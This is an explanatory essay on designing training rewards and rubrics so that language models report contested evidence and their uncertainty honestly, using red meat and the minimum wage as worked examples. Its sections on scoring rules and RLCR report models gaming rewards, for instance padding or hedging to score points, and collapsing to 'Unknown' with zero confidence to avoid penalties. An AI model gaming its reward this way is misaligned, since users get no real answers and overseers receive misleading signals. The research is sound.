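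Developers can also train on criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write criteria for medical and science questions, then trained a small model to meet them. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, their best version scored up to 28 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a simple overall mark. The grader for that version read all the criteria and chose one overall score instead of adding up fixed points. Choosing an overall score would be risky on a contested question, because Koehler found that prior beliefs affect general judgments more than narrow ones. The criteria also drew on reference answers, which contested questions lack.

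### Ten criteria for the red-meat question

Here are two invented answers to the question "Does eating less red meat protect the heart?" The first is confident:

> Yes. Studies of more than a million people have found more heart disease among those who eat more red meat, which proves that it damages the heart. You should replace it with fish or beans.

The second follows the record:

> Eating less red meat may slightly lower the risk of cardiovascular disease. In studies that followed people for about eleven years, eating three fewer servings a week was associated with about four fewer cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 people. People who eat less meat may also smoke less, which could explain the difference. Randomised trials found little or no effect, but their groups ate similar amounts of meat. Reviewers have mostly rated the evidence low or very low, though some have rated it moderate for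 strokes.

The points in the table are also invented.

| The answer … | Points | Confident answer | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. reports that people who ate less red meat had less cardiovascular disease in cohort studies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. gives the difference as a few cases or deaths per 1,000 people over about a decade | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3. reports that randomised trials found little or no effect | 3 | 0 | 3 |
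| 4. adds that the groups in those trials ate similar amounts of meat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. describes the certainty as low or very low, or reports that reviewers' ratings differ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. names something other than meat, such as smoking, that could explain the cohort results | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7. explains that reviewers disagree over whether a dose-response gradient should raise the rating | 2 | 0 | 0 |
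| 8. claims that studies have proved that red meat causes heart disease | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9. claims that studies have proved that red meat does not cause heart disease | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. tells the reader what to eat as though the evidence alone settled it | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 available | −3 | 16 |

The confident answer earns three points for a true report but then loses six. The accurate answer fails only the seventh criterion, because it gives the reviewers' ratings without explaining why they differ.

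The opposite confident answer also scores −3: "No. Trials with 54,000 people found little or no effect, which proves that red meat is safe for the heart, so you should eat as much as you like." If the third criterion were worth two points, this answer would score −4, and the reward would slightly favour the confident yes. Training can turn a small gap in scores into a strong preference, so a developer should mark both answers and look for such gaps before training starts.

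Neutral criteria can still add up to a slanted list. Without the fourth, an answer could earn full marks on the trials without revealing how little they tested. Without the sixth, the cohort studies would look stronger than they are. One remedy would be to have two writers with opposite views draft separate lists, and to keep every criterion that either of them can justify from the record. (The seventh criterion checks only that the answer explains the dispute. Fair treatment of the smaller side needs criteria of its own.)

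Adding up points can also favor an answer that reaches a false conclusion. An answer that met the first seven criteria and then declared the harm proven would score 14, while a short answer that met only the first three and made no mistakes would score 9. A developer could prevent this by capping the total at zero whenever an answer meets the eighth or ninth criterion.

"The evidence is mixed and more research is needed" scores 0, far below the accurate answer but above the confident one. A model that had not yet learned to report the studies would therefore score higher by hedging than by committing to a conclusion. Deducting four points from any answer that reports no finding would put the hedge below the confident answer.

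The list also encourages long answers, since a model can gain points by adding facts and loses none for length. A length penalty is the obvious fix, but it needs care, because when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their model's answers became shorter and more confident.

### What developers and governments ask for

AI companies already publish documents that could supply such criteria. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it planned to use the document as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback.

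*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, which OpenAI reorganised around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be open about what they do and do not know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed advice on style but kept a firmer rule on objectivity. A user may explicitly request a slant, but the model should not infer that request from a guess about what the user would like to hear.

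An August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Questions on contested topics often contain such premises. "Why did the higher minimum wage destroy so many jobs?" assumes that it destroyed many jobs, which economists dispute, and a good response would point this out before offering any explanation.

In one example from the October version, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The good response describes the decision and gives the views of supporters and critics, while the bad one has an undisclosed Democratic slant. The blogger thezvi quotes this example in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.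 One difficult case would be an empirical dispute in which one side has better evidence, where giving supporters and critics a sentence each could create false balance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), in its section on expressing uncertainty, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A grader can apply this ranking only if it knows which answer is right. Because experts disagree about red meat, nobody can tell whether a confident yes to that question should rank first or last.

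The ranking works for claims about the evidence, such as what the randomised trials found. The ten criteria in the table rank answers only on those claims.

In the same section, OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, and questions that cannot have a definitive answer, such as historical counterfactuals. Contested empirical questions have an answer that nobody yet knows, so they don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

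Some examples in the 2025 version are more useful for writing criteria. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI accepts a response that gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. It rejects responses that state a reason as fact or dismiss the matter as speculation. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, it accepts "100-150" but rejects "127". A criterion on the size of an effect should likewise accept a rounded figure, since an exact one may suggest more certainty than the studies provide.

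In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, only an explicit instruction can override the rule against factual errors, but context alone can override the guideline on expressing uncertainty. A user who seems impatient might therefore receive an answer without its caveats. OpenAI also told models to avoid expressing their uncertainty as a percentage unless asked. Criteria based on that version would have to accept wording such as "may slightly reduce".

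Models may not follow a published rule. When OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall, but an overall score can't show how they handle contested questions.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to the distinction a grader needs. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear, and should generally keep its opinion to itself where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gives no procedure for telling these cases apart.

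On red meat, a grader who treated national guidelines as the right answer would mark down an accurate summary. According to thezvi, OpenAI's text consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's centres on character and virtue. Rules are easier to turn into statements that a rater can mark true or false.

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which sets out what federal agencies must require of the language models they buy. Under its truth-seeking principle, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This last requirement suits contested questions better than OpenAI's ranking does, because a grader can apply it without knowing the right answer. Someone must still decide which information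 is reliable, and much of the dispute over red meat was about that.

The memorandum also requires ideological neutrality. The executive order behind it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. A supplier whose model accurately summarised the research on diversity training, for example, might not know how an official would judge the summary. Separate criteria tied to a public record would give the supplier and the official something to check it against.

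### Measuring how summaries go wrong

Someone has to write a new list of criteria for every question, but researchers have also built measures that work on any summary. Each measure checks for a particular kind of fault.

Summaries often stretch a finding beyond the people and conditions that the researchers studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for changes that broaden a claim, such as dropping a limit on who it covers, moving from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. For example, "participants who ate less meat had fewer strokes" might become "eating less meat prevents strokes", and then "people should eat less meat".

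The three worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies did not help, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the test is easy to repeat.

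A broad claim in the present tense can be accurate. "Smoking causes lung cancer" goes far beyond any one study, but it is correct because the evidence as a whole supports it. A grader should therefore judge the breadth of a model's claims against all the evidence when the model summarises a field, and against a single study only when it summarises that study.

A claim can also overstate the evidence even when it covers the right people. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction exceed the evidence in the rest of it. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers, found the passages, tables and figures relevant to each one, and scored its overstatement from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim first from the paper alone and then again alongside each peer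 review. James and colleagues used these scores to train a smaller system that finds the evidence and gives a score with a short justification.

Reading a review made the models slightly harsher, raising the average score by 0.028. Of the scores, 51.0 per cent went up and 32.6 per cent went down. To check the scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise each rated 30 claims. Agreement between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable agreement, but 30 claims is a small sample.

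The papers were also easier to judge than a contested literature would be, because James and colleagues kept only those whose reviewers all agreed on the overall score. This was a sensible way to reduce the effect of individual reviewers' biases on the dataset, but it means nobody knows how well the method works where experts disagree.

A developer could use this approach on contested questions by replacing the paper's evidence with an evidence record. "Red meat causes heart disease" would score near 1, and "may slightly raise the risk" near 0. But the method only measures how well a claim fits the evidence supplied with it, so a claim based on the cohort studies alone could get a perfect score if the record omitted the trials.

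An answer may also hide disagreement among its sources. Many factual checks accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even when another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that was asked whether everyone should be vaccinated. The chatbot recommended vaccination for everyone, although two of the four documents it had retrieved described exceptions, such as severe allergies.

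Their method splits an answer into single claims and has a language model label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. It then produces two scores. One is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The other is the average, across claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

With two documents on each side, the claim about vaccinating everyone would get a ratio of 0.5. Lower scores are better. Documents that support only part of a claim count as supporting it, so an answer can lower its scores by acknowledging the exceptions.

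To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 examples from existing datasets. For 93.5 per cent of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted. The most relevant examples cover controversial questions, such as whether cats understand human emotions. On these, the model missed 23 of 355 real conflicts and reported a conflict in 13 of the 79 cases that had none.

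Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the original datasets. Another 11 came from documents that contradicted themselves, such as an article that presents both sides and then favors one. This could be a bigger problem for contested scientific questions, because a good review article presents both sides in this way.

They also ran the measure on answers by three models to 100 controversial questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 51.3 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims had documents on both sides. Two prompts that asked for more balance reduced this to 50.4 and 50.2 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the milder prompt reduced the share from 53.9 to 52.0 per cent, but the stronger one raised it to 55.8. Asking a model to be balanced seems to achieve little. Liu and colleagues report more success with showing a model which of its claims were in conflict. This made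 its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test with known answers.

A developer who used this measure as a reward would need some protection against false balance. Suppose a model retrieves nine documents stating that smoking causes lung cancer and one tobacco-industry pamphlet denying it. The first score counts the claim as conflicting, just as it would if the documents had split five to five. The second gives it only 0.1, but the model could still improve on that by adding that some people disagree. The measure in effect applies the behavioural test of controversy to documents instead of people. A developer could avoid the problem by using the measure only on questions already classed as contested, and only with documents accepted in the evidence record.

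The first score also misses any claim that every document contradicts, because a claim with no support does not count as conflicting. The second score gives such a claim 1, the worst possible value, which is a good reason to use both scores.

All these measures penalise an answer only for claiming too much, so an answer that hedged every claim would score well. A developer who used them as penalties would still need criteria like the first seven in the table, which give a model points for reporting what the studies found.

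## Scoring stated uncertainty when no answer is known

Written criteria can check whether an answer includes the findings and a warning that the evidence is weak. They help less when the answer expresses uncertainty as a number, such as a 70 per cent chance that a higher minimum wage reduces employment among low-paid workers. A developer can't score that number against the truth when experts still disagree about what the truth is. What to score it against instead depends on what the number means.

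### Three meanings of 70 per cent

| Statement | What it describes | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 70 per cent chance that the claim is true." | The probability of the claim | The true answer, if anyone ever learns it |
| "70 per cent of specialists accept the claim." | The expert distribution | A survey of those specialists |
| "I'm 70 per cent confident in the evidence." | The certainty of the evidence, badly expressed | A GRADE rating and the steps behind it |

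The same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone who knows nothing about an untested drug might also give a 50 per cent chance that it causes headaches, with no evidence.

The share of specialists who accept a claim is a poor measure of how sure they are. Suppose 70 per cent answer yes when a poll asks whether a claim is true. If each of them thinks the claim 55 per cent likely and each dissenter thinks it 45 per cent likely, the average probability is 52 per cent. If those probabilities are instead 95 and 40 per cent, the average is about 79 per cent.

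A reward that confuses the share of experts who hold a view with the chance that the view is true can teach a model the wrong thing. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 on each of 100 questions, and the majority is right on 90 of them. A model that gives the majority view a 90 per cent chance of being true is well calibrated. If the developer scores that number against the survey, the reward penalises the model for being 20 points too high, and the model learns to say 70 per cent. If the majority is right on only 50 questions, perhaps because the experts all relied on the same flawed data, the model still learns to say 70 per cent, which is now overconfident. In both cases its answers match the survey exactly, so the developer sees no error.

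A model trained to treat low certainty as low probability would conclude from weak studies that red meat probably does not cause heart disease, which is the mistake in the press release about the meat guideline. It is safest to have the model separately state the probability that a claim is true, the share of experts who accept it, and the certainty of the evidence, and to score each against its own standard.

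### Why the squared gap rewards honesty

The usual score for a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the number and the outcome. Write p for the probability that a speaker actually gives to a claim and c for the one he states. He pays (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false, so he expects to pay

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Under the Brier score, a speaker who believes a claim has probability p of being true, and who states confidence c, expects a penalty of (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends only on how unsure he is, so his choice of c affects only the first, which is zero when he states what he believes. A speaker who is 70 per cent sure expects a penalty of 0.21 if he says 70 per cent, 0.25 if he says 50, and 0.30 if he says 100. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because stating his actual belief gives him the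 lowest expected penalty. He can also lower the penalty by learning more, since moving from 70 to 95 per cent sure reduces the second term from 0.21 to about 0.05.

Squaring the distance between c and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, the speaker's expected penalty would be p + c(1 − 2p), which falls steadily as c rises when p is above one half. A speaker who is 70 per cent sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A developer who chose this apparently natural penalty would therefore train the AI to be overconfident.

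Another common proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of −ln(c) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false. This penalty has no upper limit, which becomes a problem when a model can choose which answer to give.

### Rewarding a correct answer and honest confidence together

When a developer rewards a model only for correct answers, a lucky guess earns as much as a proof, and a wrong answer costs the same whether the model was certain or doubtful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a remedy called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, examines its own uncertainty and states a confidence c. With a equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

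R = a − (c − a)²

A correct answer at 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, and at 10 per cent it earns 0.19. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90 per cent confidence but only 0.01 at 10 per cent. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The model's expected score is highest, at p², when it states c = p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

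The bonus for correctness is necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 for a good guess at 60 per cent and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model could therefore get a perfect score by answering every question with nonsense and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the bonus prevents this if it is at least as large as the maximum extra penalty a correct answer can receive compared with a wrong one at the same stated confidence c. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − c)² − c², or 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

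The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics questions and on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the HotpotQA questions. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers.

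| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

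On familiar material, calibration improves greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Contested questions are more like the unfamiliar datasets, because no developer has an answer key to train on. On the unfamiliar datasets, the calibration error stayed above 0.2, which means the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. This was still about half the error of the model trained only on correctness.

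Part of the gain came from having the model write out its doubts before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues removed that step during testing, the error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking a model trained only on correctness to write out its doubts helped much less, cutting its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also ran a check that needs no answer key. If only one of several answers can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives across repeated attempts should add up to no more than 1. The sums stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. A developer could run the same check on a yes-or-no question about the minimum wage and jobs. If a model's answer is "yes, 70 per cent" on one attempt and "no, 60 per cent" on the next, the sum is 1.3, so the two answers are inconsistent whichever one is right.

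### What the 2026 studies add

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed that deliberate failure happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with various reward functions. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. By the end of some runs, the model was answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

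A subtler version of the problem arises when the reward includes a bonus for correct answers but gives the Brier penalty too much weight. If the penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. It then scores better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. On the modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 21.0 to 9.6 per cent on the hardest and from 62.7 to 53.0 per cent on the easy ones. The same reward did almost no harm on one mathematics collection but drove accuracy to nearly zero on another. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty is safe only up to a weight of 1, so a developer who wants a model to express more doubt can't simply increase the penalty.

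They also describe a range of safe rewards that differ in which error they penalize more. Models trained on these rewards tended towards overconfidence or underconfidence depending on the reward, as expected. All of this assumes that each question has a definite set of correct answers.

A reward that favours the best final behaviour can still make training harder. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that RLCR noticeably lowered accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their explanation is that a model's more confident answers tend to be its more accurate ones, so in an overconfident model, training for accuracy pushes towards those answers while training for calibration pushes away from them. They therefore apply the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. Across five mathematics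 benchmarks, their model's accuracy was 4.3 per cent above RLCR's, and its calibration error was 0.128, down from 0.435 before training.

Ma and colleagues' calibration reward also uses the average result of several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier target than the result of one attempt. They measure the plain distance between the stated confidence and this average, and Tan and colleagues object that the reward is therefore not proper. The objection matters less when the average covers many attempts, because the average is then close to p.

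Sometimes training hardly changes the stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that during 437 steps of training with an RLCR-style reward, the average confidence of a model with 14 billion parameters stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't show that the method fails in general. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this may happen because this kind of training can learn only from confidence values the model already produces. If a model never produces "60 per cent", there is no such answer to reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a different approach and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

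### Scoring against a randomly drawn expert

All of these methods need to know whether the answer was correct. The simplest substitute on a contested question is a survey. After the model states an answer and a confidence, the developer draws one of the surveyed experts at random and sets a to 1 if that expert holds the same answer. If a share s of the experts hold it, the algebra is the same as before, and the expected reward is

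s² − (c − s)²

The model now scores best by stating a confidence of s, so it learns to report the share of experts who agree with its answer. It must not present that share as the chance that the answer is true.

The majority answer still earns a higher reward. When experts split 60 to 40, the majority answer with confidence honestly stated as 60 per cent earns 0.6², or 0.36, and the minority answer with confidence honestly stated as 40 per cent earns 0.16. For two positions, the difference is 2s − 1, where s is the larger share. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for optimal training, with a penalty weight β of 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely.

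| Expert split | Majority answer earns | Minority answer earns | Majority answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 73% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 88% |
| 70 to 30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 98% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |

With a 60/40 split, the trained model would answer "yes, and 60 per cent of specialists agree" almost nine times in ten. This is much better than an unqualified yes, since every reader learns the split. But the model has learned to put the majority's answer first, and the reward does not increase when it explains why the other 40 per cent disagree.

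A developer can remove the push by not asking the model to choose a headline answer. The model instead gets a fixed list of positions and states the share of experts who hold each one. If qₖ is the stated share for position k, and aₖ is 1 for the drawn expert's position and 0 for the others, the penalty is the sum of (qₖ − aₖ)². Its expected value is the sum of (qₖ − sₖ)², where sₖ is the actual share, plus an amount that the model cannot change. On the 2013 poll about a $9 minimum wage, the best response would be 38 per cent agree, 35 per cent disagree and 26 per cent uncertain. Damani and colleagues consider full lists impractical when there are very many possible answers, but a contested question usually has only a few serious positions. None of these studies trained a model this way on scientific disputes.

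If ordinary RLCR is used with the majority position recorded as the correct answer, a is always 1 for that answer. The best stated confidence is then 100 per cent, even when 40 per cent of the experts disagree.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what this shortcut does to models that classify images and text. They looked at temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides a finished model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. In a constructed example, annotators agreed on two groups of points and split 70 to 30 on a third. Tao and colleagues fitted T to the majority labels and got 0.62, and a T below 1 makes a model more confident. Calibration error fell from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent against the majority labels, which are the standard measure, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent against labels drawn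 at random from the annotators.

More flexible adjustments did not help, because they were fitting the wrong target more closely. Fitting to the full distribution of annotators' labels did help. Across four benchmarks, the best method of this kind cut the error against the annotators by 55 to 87 per cent compared with ordinary temperature scaling. One randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as the whole distribution, since the errors of single draws average out over many items. (Two of the benchmarks used simulated disagreement about skin images, and none involved reinforcement learning.)

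That last result could save money on surveys, if it holds for experts and disputed claims. A developer might put each of many questions to one specialist instead of forty. The developer would have to choose each specialist at random, though, and the people who reply to surveys are not a random sample.

Better sampling can't remove another difference between the two problems. When annotators disagree about whether a blurred picture shows a cat or a dog, their split may be all there is to know about the label. But the effect of a minimum wage on jobs does not depend on what economists think, so a model can predict their opinions perfectly without learning anything about whether they are right.

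### Scoring forecasts of results not yet known

Nobody can look up whether minimum wages reduce employment, but a developer can ask the AI to forecast something that will become known, such as the next official employment figures, the result of a coming trial or next year's expert poll. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a question by its event, its date and a rule for deciding the outcome. Once the outcome is known, the developer can use the Brier or logarithmic score to compare the forecast with it directly, without a substitute for the truth.

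All proper scoring rules reward an honest report, so in theory the choice among them should make no difference. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters in training. They built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether American consumer prices would show a rise of at least 4 per cent over the year. They trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 of the questions, changing only the scoring rule, and tested them on the other 965. The model saw only information from before each question's cutoff date.

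All five versions did better than the untrained model. The Brier score on the test questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165 for the version trained on that score, and the version trained on the logarithmic score did almost exactly as well. The logarithmic version had the lowest calibration error, at 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier version and 0.110 before training. The weakest rule, which concentrated its penalties on forecasts near 50 per cent, produced a version with a calibration error of 0.095. Most of the events did not happen, so accuracy at low probabilities mattered most, and the model could learn little about these from a rule that hardly distinguishes between 5 and 15 per cent.

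The gains are modest. A forecaster who always gave a probability of 28.5 per cent, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between the rules may be chance. The versions also varied about sevenfold in how much text they generated during training. Some of the researchers work for the company whose software built the questions.

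Turtel and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a developer keeps that penalty, the model scores best by stating a compromise between its honest probability and the one the starting model would have given.

Applying this to a scientific dispute takes some translation. "Does eating less red meat protect the heart?" might become "Will the next large trial report a statistically significant reduction in heart disease?" The two questions can have quite different probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent chance that eating less meat helps, and the trial would detect a real benefit 60 per cent of the time and report a false one 5 per cent of the time. The honest forecast for the trial is

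0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

A reader who took 32.5 per cent as the chance that eating less meat helps would be misled, because a forecast about published studies also reflects whatever influences publication. If journals prefer papers that find job losses, a good forecaster will predict more such papers without being more confident that the losses occur.

Old studies would supply far more questions, but their results may already be available to the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish between outcomes that leak into the material given to a model and outcomes in its original training data, and either can make a poor forecaster look good. Waiting for new results avoids this problem but is slow. Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within 7 to 90 days, while a diet trial can take a decade. The researchers also dropped every question without a clear outcome, and contested questions rarely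 have one.

In practice, a developer would have to train a model on forecasts that can be checked soon and hope that it also gives honest probabilities on disputes that take longer to settle. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that the training would partly carry over. Igoe and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their model kept part of its performance in a field it had not trained on.

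### Scoring reports against other reports

For questions that will never be resolved, economists have designed payments based only on how a person's answers compare with other people's. It is difficult to reward honesty this way without also rewarding conformity. If each expert earned a point for agreeing with a colleague, anyone who expected to be in the minority would do better to lie.

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec asked respondents for two things, their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If xₖ is the share of respondents who give answer k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of their predictions for that share, then giving answer k earns

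ln(xₖ / yₖ)

A second payment rewards each respondent for predicting the shares accurately.

The reason this favours honesty is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose economists share the following picture. If minimum wages really cost low-paid workers jobs, 90 per cent of economists will conclude that they do. If not, 60 per cent will conclude it anyway, because the simplest theory predicts it. Before seeing any evidence, everyone thinks the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' rule, an economist who concludes "yes" should put the chance of real job losses at 60 per cent and expect 78 per cent of colleagues to say yes. One who concludes "no" should put the chance at 20 per cent and expect 66 per cent to say yes. If everyone reports honestly, the scores are these:

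| | Saying "yes" earns | Saying "no" earns |
|---|---|---|
| If the job losses are real (90% say yes) | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| If they are not (60% say yes) | −0.20 | 0.42 |

The economist who believes "yes" expects a score of 0.02 for answering "yes" and −0.33 for answering "no". The one who believes "no" expects 0.17 for answering "no" and −0.12 for answering "yes". Each expects to score higher by answering honestly, even though the second expects to be outvoted two to one.

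The scores also carry information about which answer is true. In this example the right answer is "no", and if 60 per cent say yes, "no" is surprisingly common, because on average the economists predicted a larger majority for "yes". A majority vote would lead to the wrong conclusion that the job losses are real. A reward based on these scores would favour the minority by 0.42 to −0.20, whereas the random expert draw favoured the majority by 0.36 to 0.16.

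In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, each expert gives only an answer. The organiser uses that answer to forecast what another expert will say, then applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast. In the example, a "yes" produces a forecast of 78 per cent that a colleague also says yes, and a "no" produces one of 66 per cent. Under the Brier score, lying worsens the expert's expected score by the square of the difference between the forecasts, 0.12², or about 0.014. That is a small incentive, and the organiser must know both percentages beforehand. Prelec's method removes the need for that knowledge by having respondents supply the predictions.

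Both methods rest on strong assumptions. The experts must start from the same view of how opinions relate to the truth, their judgments must be independent of each other given the truth, and they must treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Prelec's result also assumes a large number of respondents. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each expert expects to score best by being honest if everyone else is. But there can be other equilibria. In peer prediction, experts who all agree to say "yes" regardless of the evidence can also score well.

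A hidden campaign to sway experts would be a particular problem, because the score rewards answers that are more popular than expected. Suppose scientists expected 2 per cent of their colleagues to deny that smoking causes lung cancer, but tobacco money had raised the real figure to 5 per cent. The denial would score ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.92. The assumption of a shared starting view fails here, so the score rewards paid dissent as if it were private knowledge.

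The method also fails, less noticeably, when experts share an error. In the example, suppose 90 per cent of economists would say "yes" whether or not the job losses are real, because they all rely on the same faulty dataset. Everyone then predicts 90 per cent, and each answer scores ln(1), which is zero. Since the experts' reports no longer depend on the truth, no method of comparing them can recover it.

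This failure is more likely with language models, because copies of one model share all their training and different models share much of it. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models by rewarding an answer for how much it helped another model predict further answers to the same question. They report that this restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. This is encouraging evidence that peer prediction can counter deliberate deception, which tends to make answers less consistent with one another, but much weaker evidence that it can correct an opinion that every model picked up from similar raters.

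An even simpler approach rewards a model for stating confidence that matches the consistency of its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses to the same question and estimates the model's internal confidence in a sentence from how few of them contradict it. A model that has learned one side of the minimum-wage dispute would give the same answer every time and be rewarded for claiming near certainty. The paper's full reward guards against this by adding terms for correctness and for calibration against the facts, but those terms require known answers.

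For contested questions, the most useful part of Prelec's scheme may be the score for predictions. A model that predicts the shares qₖ when the true shares are xₖ receives the sum of xₖ · ln(qₖ / xₖ), which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If the true split is 60 to 40, predicting 90 to 10 scores −0.31. Like the fixed list of positions, this trains the model to report expert opinion accurately without rewarding it for taking a side.

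### Putting numbers into words

Most users will see words such as "probably" instead of a percentage, and OpenAI told its models in its 2025 rules to avoid percentages unless asked. A developer can still use the Brier score by assigning a probability to each phrase in advance. On the IPCC's scale, each phrase similarly corresponds to a range of probabilities.

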